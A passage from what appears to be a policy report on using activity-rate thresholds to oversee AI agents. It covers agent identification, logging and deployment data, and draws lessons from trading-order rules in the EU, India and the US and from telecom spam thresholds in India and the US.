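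Agents that use a person's login are harder to identify. People commonly give agents their passwords, and NIST warns that a business may then struggle to distinguish the agent from its customer. If a shopper places two orders by hand and an agent places 50 more from the same account, the shop's records might show 52 orders by the same person. The shop might suspect an agent because of the speed, but it couldn't confirm this from the account name alone.

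Some agents also look like ordinary visitors to websites. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 agents they studied published stable identifying details and network addresses that a website could check. Six presented themselves as the Chrome browser and connected from home or local network addresses. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website use a public key to confirm that they came from that product. The site still needs other information to tell which customer's agent sent a request.

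Websites may be able to recognise agents that don't identify themselves. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) and *FP-Agent* (2026) study fingerprinting, which looks for patterns that distinguish one kind of agent from another. A fingerprint might show that an account belongs to an agent, but applying a rate trigger also requires the operator's name. It would also be unfair to impose legal duties based on a guess. Fingerprinting is better suited to deciding which accounts to investigate.

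Sub-agents, which an agent starts to do parts of its task, create another gap. If an agent starts ten sub-agents and each takes 60 consequential actions an hour, none reaches a trigger of 100 an hour, but together they take 600. This can happen without any attempt to avoid the rule, because dividing a large task is a normal way to finish it sooner.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) explains why existing logins don't solve this. OAuth tokens, a common type of access token, let a person give software limited access to an account without sharing a password. They can help a service trace an action, but they can't link sub-agents to the agent that created them or connect one agent's activity across services. A log would need to record which agent started each sub-agent. Reid and colleagues recommend recording the whole chain, including actions and handoffs between agents, and giving each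 copy of an agent its own lasting identifier.

### Identifiers and standard logs in 2026

Researchers proposed agent identifiers well before most businesses used agents. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggested attaching an identifier to some of an agent's outputs, including requests to tools, so that people could trace an action to the agent and to its user, developer and deployer. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposed identifying individual instances, such as one chat session, much as a registration identifies one aircraft. It argued that the case for identifiers was strongest when a system makes financial transactions or contacts people.

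An identifier for each session would be too narrow for measuring a rate. If the refund agent opens a new session for every customer, a service would record 40 sessions with one refund each, and no session would come near a threshold. The identifier must therefore also point to the agent or operator behind the sessions. Booth and colleagues asked whether an agent's identity details should be fixed or change with each task. If the details change and nothing links the old identity to the new one, the count starts again from zero.

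Businesses seem to want a common system for identifying agents. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that companies including Okta and Cloudflare told NIST that agents should have unique credentials that others can verify. They also wanted a way to cancel an agent's access at machine speed, which would help a service stop a fast agent before the service's losses grew. Respondents thought NIST's current digital identity guidelines were a good foundation but incomplete for agents.

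Progress on a standard has been slower than the spread of agents. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST's paper received more than 600 responses, but the project to demonstrate the technology was still only planned in November 2026. The project's page at NIST's cybersecurity centre, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NCCoE), lists it as open for comments. Several parts already exist, including OAuth and SPIFFE, which gives programs cryptographic identities. NIST considers these a workable start for businesses but says that work on linking consumers' agents to their users is at an early stage.

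Standardized logging is somewhat more developed. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets out common names for the information that agent software records. It has fields for the agent, the conversation and the model, and a separate type of record for running a tool. Recording the text of the conversation is optional, so an operator could share the information needed to count actions without sharing what its customers wrote.

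These conventions alone would not produce an action rate. A lookup and a refund can both appear as tool calls, so somebody must still list which tools are consequential. The conventions require the agent's identifier only "if applicable", and a company can comply with the format while running agents that it doesn't log. Greptime (2026), a database company, reported in May that the conventions were still in development and that every recent release had changed them. A law that named specific fields now might soon be out of date, but a law could instead require operators to keep a record of the time, tool, result and responsible agent for every consequential action, in whatever format they chose.

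### What the field data measure

Available data on deployed agents show much about what they can do, less about what they actually do, and very little about how fast they do it. The best direct evidence is Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, in which Claude classified a random sample of roughly one million tool calls made through the company's public API in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude classified 0.8% of the calls as irreversible.

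Claude also classified 80% of the calls as coming from agents with some kind of safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73% as seeming to involve a human in some way. Anthropic regards these figures as upper limits because Claude often labeled calls as involving a human when none was involved. People seemed to be involved in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. Nearly half of all calls were for software engineering, so the results may not apply well to an agent that pays customers.

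Anthropic checked the classifications against internal data where it could, but privacy rules prevented its staff from reading the calls in the sample. The sampling method also favours agents that make many calls. A coding agent that edits files 500 times is 500 times as likely to appear as an agent that sends one email, even though the email is harder to undo. The 0.8% figure is therefore a share of calls, not the share of agents that do something irreversible.

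The average share of tool calls that are irreversible, 0.8%, doesn't show how many irreversible actions a particular agent takes per hour. At that share, an agent that made 1,000 tool calls an hour would take eight, but an agent that only sent emails at the same pace might take 1,000. Anthropic's figures for coding sessions don't provide an action rate either. Dividing the average of about ten actions per human prompt by the median 45-second stretch of work would give about 13 actions a minute, but this would combine an average and a median from different samples.

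Automatic classification would need to be very accurate before a regulator could use it for a trigger. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 tool calls an hour, of which eight are irreversible, and a classifier finds all eight but also mislabels 2% of the others. It would flag about 28 actions as irreversible, three and a half times the true number. This kind of error matters less when an operator lists its consequential tools in advance, because the software then only has to match names.

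For *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute collected 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. The tools came from 19,388 servers, which are packages of one or more tools that use the Model Context Protocol. Claude sorted the tools into those that read information, those that help with reasoning and those that act by changing something outside the agent. Fourteen people each checked 100 tools and agreed with Claude's choice 81% of the time.

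Action tools rose from 27% of downloads at the start of the period to 65% at the end. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a shorter account of the same research, gives a starting share of 24% but shows the same trend. The number of servers with tools for making payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. This is strong evidence that developers are giving agents more ways to act, including in finance, where mistakes can be expensive.

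But download figures show how often a server is installed, not how many actions agents take with it. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers, and counted each download as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has three tools for reading accounts and one for making payments, one download adds three reading tools and one action tool to the total, whether the agent then makes 500 payments or none. The public figures also leave out the copies of tools that many large businesses keep for themselves.

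The 65% for action tools and the 0.8% for irreversible calls are compatible because Stein counted downloads of tools that can change something, including file editors, while Anthropic counted actual calls that seemed impossible to undo. Download figures can't show what share of tool calls are consequential actions.

General-purpose tools make the remaining gap harder to close. These include tools that control a web browser or run any code the agent generates, and they rose from 41% to 50% of downloads. A tool named "send payment" has an obvious purpose, but an agent can use a browser to read the news or empty a bank account. Stein acknowledges that tool tracking becomes less informative as agents rely more on general-purpose tools, and would stop being useful if agents built their own tools as needed.

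Stein suggests that future research in finance should measure agents' share of all transactions and whether those transactions are concentrated in short periods. These measurements would be much closer to an action rate. Payment companies already have the times and amounts of transactions, but they would still need a reliable way to tell which ones came from agents.

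## What happened when trading rules counted orders and trades?

Exchanges already keep the kind of record that regulators lack for AI agents. Their computers log every order and trade, with its time and the member that sent it, so identifying who has crossed a threshold is fairly easy. The EU and India have rules that use such counts. The United States proposed one in 2016 and withdrew it four years later. Exchanges in Oslo and Milan charged members that sent too many orders for each trade. Firms could usually calculate whether they were over a threshold, but it is much less clear that the counts improved oversight.

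### Two or four messages a second

A trading firm sends messages to an exchange, such as new orders, quotes and cancellations. Most messages never lead to a trade, so a message is closer to an agent's tool call than to a completed payment.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2017) treats a firm's message rate as high if it averages at least 2 messages a second in one financial instrument, such as a company's shares, or at least 4 a second across all the instruments on a trading venue. Over a trading day of eight and a half hours, 2 a second amounts to 61,200 messages and 4 a second to 122,400.

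MiFID II, the EU's main law on trading, classifies a firm as a high-frequency trader only if it meets two conditions besides a high message rate. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, sets them out in its *MiFID II/MiFIR review report on Algorithmic Trading* (2021). The firm must use equipment intended to reduce delays, such as computers placed next to the exchange's, and its system must handle individual orders without human intervention. A firm that sent ten messages a second over an ordinary connection would not meet the definition.

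A message counts only if the instrument has a liquid market, meaning that people can readily buy and sell it, and, in general, only if the firm is trading with its own money. A broker also leaves out messages that clients send directly to the venue using the broker's trading code, because otherwise a broker with thousands of slow clients could look like one very fast trader.

Firms that trade only with their own money can often avoid authorisation as an investment firm, but they lose that exemption if they use a high-frequency technique. They must then apply for authorisation, meet the law's organisational requirements, accept supervision and keep extra records. Slower algorithmic traders also have duties, including notifying regulators and controlling the risks of their software, but using an algorithm does not by itself require authorisation.

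Firms must check their own status at least once a month, according to ESMA's *High-Frequency Trading (HFT) technique* (2017), a published answer to a question about the rule. If a firm asks, a venue must give it an estimate of its average message rate over the previous 12 months, two weeks after each month ends. The venue relies on the firm to identify which messages to count, so the firm remains responsible for making sure the estimate includes the right ones. An unauthorised firm that meets the full definition must apply for authorisation immediately.

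A twelve-month average can identify firms that are always fast, but it is nearly useless for spotting a fault. Suppose a fault makes a firm that normally sends few messages send 1,000 a second for 45 minutes, the length of Knight Capital's fault. Those 2.7 million messages would raise the firm's average over 250 trading days by only about 0.35 a second. The firm would probably stay below both thresholds, and if it did cross one, the estimate would arrive weeks after the damage. EU law deals with faults separately, for example by requiring algorithmic traders to have a way to shut their systems off.

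### Why the EU kept its threshold

The message rate seems to have brought few firms, if any, under supervision. When ESMA asked national regulators, none reported authorising a firm solely because it used a high-frequency technique. High-frequency trading was common, making up around 60% of share trading on the venues that supplied data for 2018 and 2019. But the firms doing it usually needed authorisation anyway, because they were members of an exchange or had direct electronic access, which lets a firm send orders under a member's code. Some also traded for clients, which requires authorisation too.

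The message-rate threshold would matter more if firms trading only for themselves no longer needed authorisation just because they have direct electronic access, as ESMA recommended. The high-frequency rule would still apply to these firms, so their message rate could determine which of them needed authorisation.

The thresholds also apply to each venue separately. ESMA calculated from firms' notifications that the average algorithmic trader is active on roughly four venues. A firm that sent 3 messages a second to each of four venues, spread over many shares, would send 12 a second in total without reaching either threshold.

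About half of the respondents to the regulator's consultation, including trading venues, were broadly satisfied with the definition. Many of the critics thought it covered too many firms. They wanted to exclude market makers, which continually offer to buy and sell so that others can trade, and firms that trade to offset risks from their clients' business. A couple of respondents wanted a broader rule that also counted trading for clients, because the technology is no less risky when a firm uses it for someone else.

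Critics also disagreed about whether the thresholds should change over time. ESMA acknowledged that as trading gets faster, a fixed rate may no longer separate high-frequency traders from other algorithmic traders. Some respondents suggested higher thresholds, or measures of delay and bandwidth that regulators would update using data from venues. Others objected that a moving threshold would leave firms unsure whether the law applied to them.

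ESMA kept both thresholds, having decided that the responses, some of which contradicted each other, and its experience with the rule did not justify a change. This decision only weakly supports the numbers, because the argument was mostly about which firms to include, and there was little evidence on whether firms above 2 or 4 messages a second caused more disruption. The UK also kept both numbers when it took the rule into its own law after leaving the EU.

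### India's ten orders a second

India's rule for individual investors counts orders over a much shorter window. An investor might write a program that buys a share whenever its price falls below a certain level, and connect it to a broker's API, which lets programs send orders. The investor must register the program if it sends more than 10 orders a second to an exchange, as Finsec Law Advisors' *NSE Releases Implementation Standards for Retail Participation in Algorithmic Trading* explains. The broker submits the details to the exchange, which gives the program an identifier. Any later change to the program's logic needs fresh approval.

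A program that stays within the limit of 10 orders a second doesn't need registration, but its orders still carry a tag. The National Stock Exchange of India's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* confirms that every order a client sends through an API counts as algorithmic, even within that limit. The exchange can therefore tell which orders came from programs without guessing from their speed.

Brokers must monitor orders live and reject any above the limit unless they come from a registered algorithm. If an unregistered program sent 15 orders in one second, the broker would have to reject five. The limit therefore both triggers registration and caps unregistered programs. An EU firm can exceed its threshold for weeks before finding out, whereas in India the excess orders should never reach the exchange.

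Counting orders only works if the broker knows whose program is sending them. According to Finsec Law Advisors, the broker gives each client a unique key, and clients must connect from a fixed internet address, which they can change at most once a week and share only with family members. Supplying algorithms to investors triggers a stricter rule at any order rate. The supplier needs the exchange's approval and must register every algorithm.

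Brokers took longer than planned to prepare for the framework. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) issued it in February 2025 and meant it to start that August. In a circular that September, SEBI (2025) explained that most brokers needed more time to change their systems after the exchanges clarified and modified the requirements. Brokers that were ready could start on 1 October, while the others had to meet a series of deadlines for registering products and joining a test session. From 5 January 2026, brokers that had missed the deadlines could not take on new retail clients for this kind of trading. The framework has applied to all brokers since 1 April 2026. The delays suggest that tagging and live checks take considerable work, even for companies that already handle every order.

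### Why the US regulator preferred completed trades

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates American markets in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now. In 2015 it proposed Regulation AT, a set of rules on automated trading. Firms in a new category, "AT Persons", would have to control the risks of their orders, test and monitor their software, and preserve its source code. The category included some firms that traded only with their own money and had never had to register. The CFTC expected the category to cover at most about 420 firms, but several critics thought it could cover thousands.

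The CFTC's revised proposal, *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), responded by limiting AT Person status to firms that traded an average of at least 20,000 contracts a day over six months. The count would include trades a firm made for itself and for customers, in all products on all US futures exchanges. Using exchange records from the first half of 2016, the CFTC estimated that about 120 firms would qualify. It warned that the true figure might be higher because some records identified only the broker, not the firm behind the trade.

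Companies under common control would have to add their trades together. If three affiliates each averaged 9,000 contracts a day, none would reach the threshold alone, but their combined 27,000 would exceed it. If one of them registered, the other two would not have to, because their combined 18,000 would be below the threshold. The CFTC took this aggregation rule from its existing rules for swap dealers.

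An anti-evasion clause also prohibited trading through several entities to avoid registration. The CFTC's examples were a trader that divides its business among shell companies, each below the threshold, and a firm that stops trading partway through the year and continues through a newly formed company. To apply this clause, a regulator has to prove why somebody set up the companies. That is harder than proving who controls them, which the aggregation rule depends on, because ownership records often show control.

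A firm that crossed the threshold in either half of the calendar year would have 30 days to register and 90 days to comply. It could leave the category only after two consecutive six-month periods below the threshold. A firm that averaged 21,000 contracts a day in one period, 19,000 in the next and 21,000 in the one after would remain an AT Person throughout. Without this delay, it might drop its controls and have to rebuild them six months later.

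The CFTC considered counting messages, as European regulators do, but preferred completed trades because they set prices and transfer risk between firms. It wanted a measure that would identify the largest participants whatever their strategy, that firms could calculate easily, and that it could check against its own data. It chose a six-month window to smooth out seasonal peaks and days of unusually heavy trading.

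Canada's industry regulator, IIROC, studied traders with a high ratio of orders to trades. *HFT Impact Assessed* (Flanagan, 2013) reports that they made up 11% of all traders and sent 94% of order messages, but accounted for only 22% of the shares traded. A rule that counted messages would therefore apply almost entirely to this group, while a rule that counted trades would apply mostly to other firms. But a count of trades would miss a faulty program that flooded an exchange with orders and cancellations without completing a trade.

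### Objections to the 20,000-contract threshold

Several trading firms argued at a public meeting in June 2016 that even a small volume of trading could endanger the market. One was KCG, the company that Knight Capital had become after a merger. Others said that any number would be arbitrary or that firms would change their trading to stay below it.

The CFTC addressed the problem of small traders by keeping basic controls separate from the threshold. Every electronic order would pass through risk controls twice, at the exchange and at either the broker or the trading firm, no matter how little the firm traded. The threshold would determine only which firms were responsible for their own controls and had additional duties to test, monitor and keep records. A small firm with dangerous software would still face limits on its orders, but nobody would check how it had tested the software.

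An average over half a year could also miss a firm that traded rarely but heavily. A firm that traded 500,000 contracts a day on only four of 125 trading days would average 16,000 a day. The CFTC asked for comments on whether to average only over the days when a firm traded, which would give this firm a figure of 500,000.

The count also treated every contract alike, even though some are worth far more than others. The CFTC accepted this to keep the calculation simple, but asked whether to weight certain trades differently or set a separate threshold for each exchange or group of products. Either change would make the number a better guide to a firm's importance but harder to calculate.

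### Principles in place of a count

The threshold never took effect, because the CFTC voted three to two in June 2020 to withdraw the whole proposal. In *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), the majority rejected requiring firms that held no customers' money to register, allowing access to source code without a subpoena, and setting detailed rules on which risk controls to use. The chairman, Heath Tarbert, also criticised Regulation AT for assuming that automated trading was inherently riskier than other electronic trading. He argued that its 2015 list of controls would have stayed fixed while markets changed.

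At the same time, the CFTC proposed three principles that would require exchanges to adopt rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruption from electronic trading, apply risk controls to all electronic orders, and report significant disruptions to the regulator. Each exchange could choose its own limits as long as they were reasonable. Tarbert thought exchanges understood the risks on their own systems better than the regulator did and had good reason to control them.

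Rostin Behnam, one of the two commissioners who voted against the withdrawal, objected that the principles were only three sentences long and required nothing new. He also pointed to September and October 2019, when activity in Eurodollar futures, a type of interest-rate contract, reportedly generated ten times as much data as before. The exchange responded by increasing its penalties for excessive messages and disconnecting repeat offenders. Behnam approved but argued that the CFTC could have prevented the surge by requiring limits on messages beforehand.

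Supporters of the principles could reply that the exchange had dealt with the problem without a number set by law. The episode offers little evidence about the threshold of 20,000 contracts, since a surge in messages may not involve many trades. But it shows why an exchange would want its own message limits, whatever the regulator counts.

The withdrawal is also poor evidence against activity thresholds in general. Much of the opposition concerned source code, registration and the detailed controls, and no firm ever had to comply with the threshold. Dan Berkovitz, the other commissioner who voted against withdrawal, accepted that parts of Regulation AT may have gone too far but thought its work on identifying and controlling risks was still useful.

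### Charging for excessive orders

In 2012, Norway, Italy and Canada each introduced a fee that made it more expensive to send large numbers of orders. The Oslo and Milan exchanges based theirs on an order-to-trade ratio, the number of orders a trader sends for each trade it completes. This ratio doesn't measure speed, so fast and slow traders can have the same ratio. Canada's regulator instead charged for every message.

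| Place | Start in 2012 | What led to a fee | Size of the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 1 September | More than 70 orders for each executed order in a month | 0.05 Norwegian kroner for each message above the ratio |
| Italy | 2 April | More than 100 orders for each trade in a day, for most shares | 0.01 to 0.025 euros, rising with the ratio, up to 1,000 euros a day for each firm |
| Canada | 1 April | Every message | About 0.02 cents a message in the first month |

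Supporters of such fees had different aims. Exchanges and high-frequency traders mainly wanted to stop badly written programs from wasting capacity. Regulators also worried about manipulation, such as placing orders to mislead other traders and cancelling them before anyone could accept. *Order to trade ratios and their impact on Italian stock market quality*, an early study from the UK Government Office for Science, warned that these aims call for different designs. A fee that removes pointless messages may do little to stop a manipulator who expects to earn more than the fee.

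The Oslo stock exchange tried to charge only for orders that didn't benefit other traders. *Throttling hyperactive robots* (Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard, 2018) explains that the exchange did not count orders that stayed open for more than a second, or changes that offered a better price or a larger quantity. A trader who had 1,000 executed orders in a month and sent 100,000 messages that counted would get the first 70,000 free and pay 1,500 kroner for the other 30,000. The exchange ignored executed orders worth less than 500 kroner to keep traders from increasing their free allowance by making many tiny trades.

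Traders with high ratios reduced them after the fee began. Jørgensen and colleagues looked at individual traders' ratios in individual stocks. In the 64 cases where the ratio was above 50 in May 2012, it had fallen by an average of 36% by September. In the 2,311 cases with lower ratios in May, it had risen by an average of 54%. Some of this contrast probably isn't due to the fee, because unusually high numbers in one month tend to be followed by lower ones, and unusually low numbers by higher ones.

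Other comparisons also make the effect look less certain. The average ratio across the market was 24.4 in the autumn of 2011, 17.3 in the spring of 2012 and 16.7 that autumn, so most of the decline happened before the fee. The researchers also compared stocks the fee was likely to affect with stocks it was unlikely to affect. The ratio fell by about 11 more in the first group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

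Market quality in Oslo barely changed. The spread (the gap between the best prices for buying and selling), the depth (the amount on offer at those prices) and volatility did not change significantly in the affected stocks compared with the others. There was also no sign that Oslo had become a worse place to trade than other exchanges that handled the same shares.

The results were worse in Italy. Friederich and Payne (2015), in *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity*, found that depth collapsed in the most heavily traded stocks after the fee began. Individual trades also moved prices more, although spreads did not change. A comparison group of stocks from elsewhere in Europe showed no similar decline. Total depth across all the electronic venues that traded the Italian shares also fell, so the missing orders had not simply moved to another exchange.

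The difference may be due to how the two exchanges designed their fees. Italy made no exception for orders that stayed open or improved the price. It also calculated the ratio daily, whereas Oslo's monthly calculation let traders offset a hectic day with a quiet one. Market makers were particularly exposed because they have to revise their offers whenever news arrives. If they can't do so cheaply, they risk trading at an outdated price, and may protect themselves by offering to trade less. Friederich and Payne cite research on a Nordic market in which market making accounted for more than 80% of high-frequency traders' orders.

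Canada's fee also fell on market makers. Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013), in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*, found that the number of messages dropped by about 30% in the first month and that spreads across the market rose by 9%. A later version of the study, *Do Retail Investors Suffer from High Frequency Traders?*, put the rise in market-wide spreads at 13%. It also found that the spreads ordinary investors paid rose by 9%, whereas the earlier version had found no change.

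A fee of about 0.02 cents had a large effect, but Malinova and colleagues point out that traders did not know the price in advance. The regulator divided its costs among traders by their share of all messages but did not publish the total number, so a trader deciding how many orders to send in April had to guess how many everyone else would send. This uncertainty may have caused some of the reduction, in which case a fee announced beforehand might have done less harm.

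### What would carry over to AI agents?

Exchanges have a standard set of messages, so two auditors who agreed on which ones to count should reach the same total. AI agents' actions have no such standard unit, so a trading rule would be easiest to adapt to payments.

Choosing whether to count messages or trades is much like choosing whether to count tool calls or consequential actions. Experience in Canada and Italy suggests that a broad count can discourage useful activity. A refund agent that looks up a purchase twice before paying is safer than one that looks it up once, but it would count as more active under a trigger based on tool calls. To stay below the threshold, an operator might remove the second check. Counting only refunds would avoid this, much as the Oslo exchange avoided charging for orders that helped other traders.

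An exchange also knows its members and can disconnect them, whereas a bank or online shop often can't tell an agent from a customer. India made automated orders identifiable by requiring a tag on each one, even at rates far below its threshold for registration. A payment company could similarly require operators to label their agents' payments, then reject those above a certain rate unless the operator had registered. Its threshold would need to be much lower than India's, because even the faulty refund agent works at only an eighteenth of that rate.

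Futures exchanges send their trading records to the CFTC, so it could estimate a firm's total across all exchanges. No authority receives a combined record of an operator's payments, messages and file deletions, so applying Regulation AT's aggregation rule to AI agents would help only if operators had to report their own totals and someone could check them.

Some features of the trading rules don't depend on a central record. A regulator could require basic controls for every agent and use the threshold only for additional duties, as the CFTC proposed. It could also keep an operator in the higher oversight tier until its rate had stayed low for some time. The EU's experience suggests first checking whether operators above a threshold already have the same duties for another reason. If every company that lets an agent make payments already needed a licence, a rate trigger for licensing would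 add nothing.

The order-to-trade ratio might be useful as an alarm. A refund agent normally receives a confirmation for almost every refund it requests. In the retry loop it receives none, so an alarm set to fire after five unconfirmed requests for the same order would fire even if the agent were working at its usual pace. The alarm would not fire for an agent that sent refunds to the wrong people and received a confirmation for each one.

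## How have phone, text and email networks used volume thresholds?

Unlike stock exchanges, which count orders from members they know, phone, text and email networks carry messages from almost anyone. An automated message costs so little that a sender can profit even if nearly everybody ignores it. India's telecom rules identify suspicious callers partly by how many calls they make in a day, and American phone companies look for bursts of short calls. Google imposes stricter duties on anyone who sends about 5,000 emails a day to Gmail accounts. For business texts, American carriers instead check the sender first and then let it send more.

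### Counting calls without hearing them

A phone company can see how many people a number calls in a day, how long those people stay on the line and whether anyone calls back. It can't filter a call by content before the call interrupts someone, because there is no content until that person answers. Texts and emails have content that a filter can examine, but a sender can reword them in seconds. Volume is harder to disguise, because a telemarketer who wants 10,000 people to hear an offer has to place at least 10,000 calls.

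High volume doesn't prove that anything is wrong. A school that closes for snow might call 800 families in ten minutes with a 15-second recording, which looks much like a sales campaign. Networks therefore tend to combine volume with other evidence, such as complaints.

The companies that run the networks count the traffic. The caller's phone company can count every call from a number, while the recipient's company sees only the calls that reach its own customers. But the caller's company also earns money from those calls, and the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) found that phone companies were sometimes lax with bulk senders for commercial reasons. TRAI's *Telecom Commercial Communications Customer Preference (Second Amendment) Regulations, 2025* (2025) set a penalty of 5,000 rupees for each failure to act against an unregistered sender and gave the regulator live access to the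 companies' databases. A model provider that counted its customers' actions would have a similar conflict of interest, since it charges them for use.

### India's unregistered telemarketers

Businesses in India must register before they make sales calls or send commercial texts, and must use special numbers or sender names. Unregistered telemarketers avoid this by calling from ordinary ten-digit numbers to look like private subscribers. Complaints about them doubled from 855,771 in 2021 to 1,747,327 in 2024, according to TRAI, while complaints about registered telemarketers fell from 428,290 to 191,430. Registration may have improved the behaviour of those who signed up, or some of the worst senders may have stopped registering.

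Until 2025, an unregistered telemarketer in India received a warning for the first violation, a cap of 20 calls and 20 texts a day for six months for the second, and disconnection for up to two years for the third. The main weakness of this process was that it began with complaints. A consultation paper by TRAI (2024) explained that spammers often make many calls or send many texts in a very short time, so much of the spam had arrived before anyone complained and the cap took effect.

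The paper proposed a test based on calling patterns. A number that made more than 50 calls in a day would become suspect if it also met any one of these conditions that day:

- More than 60% of the calls went to different people.
- The average call lasted less than ten seconds.
- The number received fewer than one call for every five it made.
- More than half of the calls went unanswered.

A similar test for texts also started at 50 a day. Separately, if four or more numbers had been active on the same device within a month, all of them would become suspect.

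The 2025 regulations kept most of this structure, including the four-number device test, but left out the figures for calls and texts, which TRAI can set and change separately. They also dropped the condition about unanswered calls, after one respondent objected that networks keep no record of them.

Under another proposal, phone companies would have texted at least 5% of a heavy caller's recipients on the same day to ask whether the call was a sales call. One respondent pointed out that call records take 24 to 36 hours to reach the database, and that the texts might themselves become spam. TRAI accepted that same-day analysis of these records was impossible and dropped the idea. A daily threshold can therefore be useless for stopping a burst even when the count is accurate, though some companies have since built separate systems that flag calls in near real time.

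### Where to set the number

TRAI argued for a threshold of 50 calls a day because very few people make that many. Its paper gives the average number of daily calls from each of India's 1.17 billion mobile subscriptions in the first quarter of 2024, so we can work out how many would exceed different thresholds.

| Average calls a day | Subscriptions above that level | Share of all subscriptions |
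|---|---|---|
| 10 | 171 million | 14.7% |
| 50 | 1.46 million | 0.13% |
| 100 | 78,703 | 0.007% |
| 200 | 4,613 | 0.0004% |
| 500 | 140 | 0.00001% |

Raising the threshold from 50 to 200 calls would cut the number of subscriptions to examine from 1.46 million to fewer than 5,000, but a spammer could then make four times as many calls from each number without attracting attention. No comparable figures exist for AI agents, so a regulator choosing a threshold of 100 payments an hour would not know whether it covered ten operators or most of them.

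The table also understates how many numbers would exceed a daily threshold on at least one day. A number that made 1,000 calls on one day and five on each of the other 90 days of the quarter would average about 16 a day, well below 50. The proposed rule counts each day separately, so it would catch this number.

The other conditions exclude some innocent callers but not all. Suppose a courier rings 80 customers a day to say that a parcel is at the door. Nearly every call goes to a different person and lasts a few seconds, so the courier would meet two of the proposed conditions, and one is enough to be flagged. This mistake does little harm if a flag only leads somebody to look more closely, but much more if it can get the courier's phone cut off.

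### From complaints to automatic flags

At first, India reserved its serious penalties for senders who had drawn complaints. TRAI (2025) reports that the threshold for action changed from ten complaints against a sender within seven days to five within ten days. The complaints must come from different recipients. Once a sender reaches the threshold, the phone company suspends outgoing service on all the sender's lines, including any that made no sales calls, and gives the sender a chance to respond. If it confirms the violation, every phone company in India bars the sender's outgoing calls and texts for 15 days. A repeat violation leads to disconnection for a year and blacklisting.

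Meanwhile, the companies mostly used their pattern-detection systems to show customers a spam warning. TRAI's *Direction* (2026), issued in February, found that these warnings did not deter senders and ordered the companies to act on the flags as well. The recipient's company must pass a flagged number to the caller's company within two hours. The companies then look for other numbers belonging to the same sender, and if they have flagged at least five within ten days, they must check the sender's identity. A second instance requires an in-person visit, followed by a 15-day bar if the visit confirms misuse. Later instances can lead to disconnection for a year.

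TRAI amended the regulations again on 18 September and 4 November 2026. Kumar reports in *Trai Orders Telecom Firms To Act Against AI-Flagged Spammers Without Consumer Complaints* that the September amendment made the penalties harsher. Five flagged numbers in ten days now trigger the 15-day bar at the first violation, even if nobody has complained. A delivery firm with five busy couriers could plausibly meet that count, and a mistake would bar the whole firm. For AI agents, using automatic flags to start an identity check, as the February direction did, seems better than using them to impose a penalty.

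IANS's *TRAI tightens spam rules, mandates pre-declaration for robocalls* (2026) reports that senders must now declare automated calls in advance and pay 0.05 rupees for each. A campaign of 10,000 calls would cost only 500 rupees, so the charge would mainly deter senders who expect to earn almost nothing from each call.

The early results are hard to interpret. Free Press Journal's *TRAI Cracks Down On Spam Calls* reports that automated systems flagged 19.9 billion suspected spam calls and texts between July and September 2026. The companies acted against more than 124,000 telecom resources, such as phone numbers and lines, and blacklisted 374 entities. If those resources had produced all the flagged traffic, each would have averaged about 1,700 calls and texts a day. A company's trunk line could carry that many, but almost every mobile number in the 2024 table sent far fewer, so much of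 the flagged traffic probably came from senders who faced no action.

Complaints reached 1.53 million in those three months, about three times the quarterly average for 2024. But TRAI had made complaining much easier in 2025, for example by giving people seven days to complain instead of three and no longer requiring them to register their preferences first. The September amendment also came too late in the quarter to have had much effect. The increase therefore doesn't show that spam tripled or that the rules failed.

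### Spreading calls over many numbers

A telemarketer can get around a limit on each number by spreading calls across many numbers. With a threshold of 50 calls a day, somebody who wants to make 10,000 calls in a day can make 50 from each of 200 numbers. The device test makes this more expensive. A phone that uses more than three numbers in a month raises suspicion, so the telemarketer would need at least 67 phones to avoid it. The regulations also require phone companies to look for SIM boxes, machines that hold many SIM cards and place calls through all of them.

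Senders can also spread their calls over several phone companies. TRAI found that suspected spammers quickly moved to another company and got new numbers there, so a bar now applies across every company. To help detect these senders, the February direction makes companies share the identity details behind a flagged number. Under its deadlines, up to five business days can pass after the first flag before the companies know whether the sender has reached the threshold of five. That delay is acceptable for deciding who may keep a phone line, but the faulty refund agent would issue 240,000 refunds in five days.

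The Indian rule adds up flagged numbers, not calls. If all 200 numbers made exactly 50 calls a day, a test that began above 50 would flag none of them and the companies would have nothing to add up, whereas adding up the calls would give 10,000 a day. The companies' systems can also flag a number for other patterns, and TRAI lets them keep their methods secret. The secrecy makes it harder for a telemarketer to stay just below the threshold, but also harder for an innocent caller to show that a flag was wrong.

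The equivalent mistake with AI agents would be to count how many of an operator's agents exceed a threshold instead of measuring the operator's throughput. India can link a sender's phone numbers only because customers must prove their identity to get a number. But a telemarketer can still evade the rule by registering numbers under other people's names.

### Call blocking without a fixed threshold

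In June 2019, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, ruled that they may block calls that are likely to be unwanted without asking each customer first, as long as customers can opt out (Federal Register, 2019). The companies may use any "reasonable analytics" to identify these calls, and the ruling gives examples instead of setting a numerical threshold. The National Law Review's list of examples includes large bursts of calls in a short time, a low average call length, a low share of calls that connect, and sequential dialling, in which a caller works through numbers in order.

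The FCC worried that stricter requirements would help callers evade blocking and stop companies from adapting as calling patterns changed. A telemarketer can stay within a known limit of 50 calls a day, but has to guess what counts as "large bursts." The drawback of this flexibility is that two companies can treat the same caller differently. Companies may block a caller that exceeds the threshold, but the caller takes on no duty, such as registering or proving its identity.

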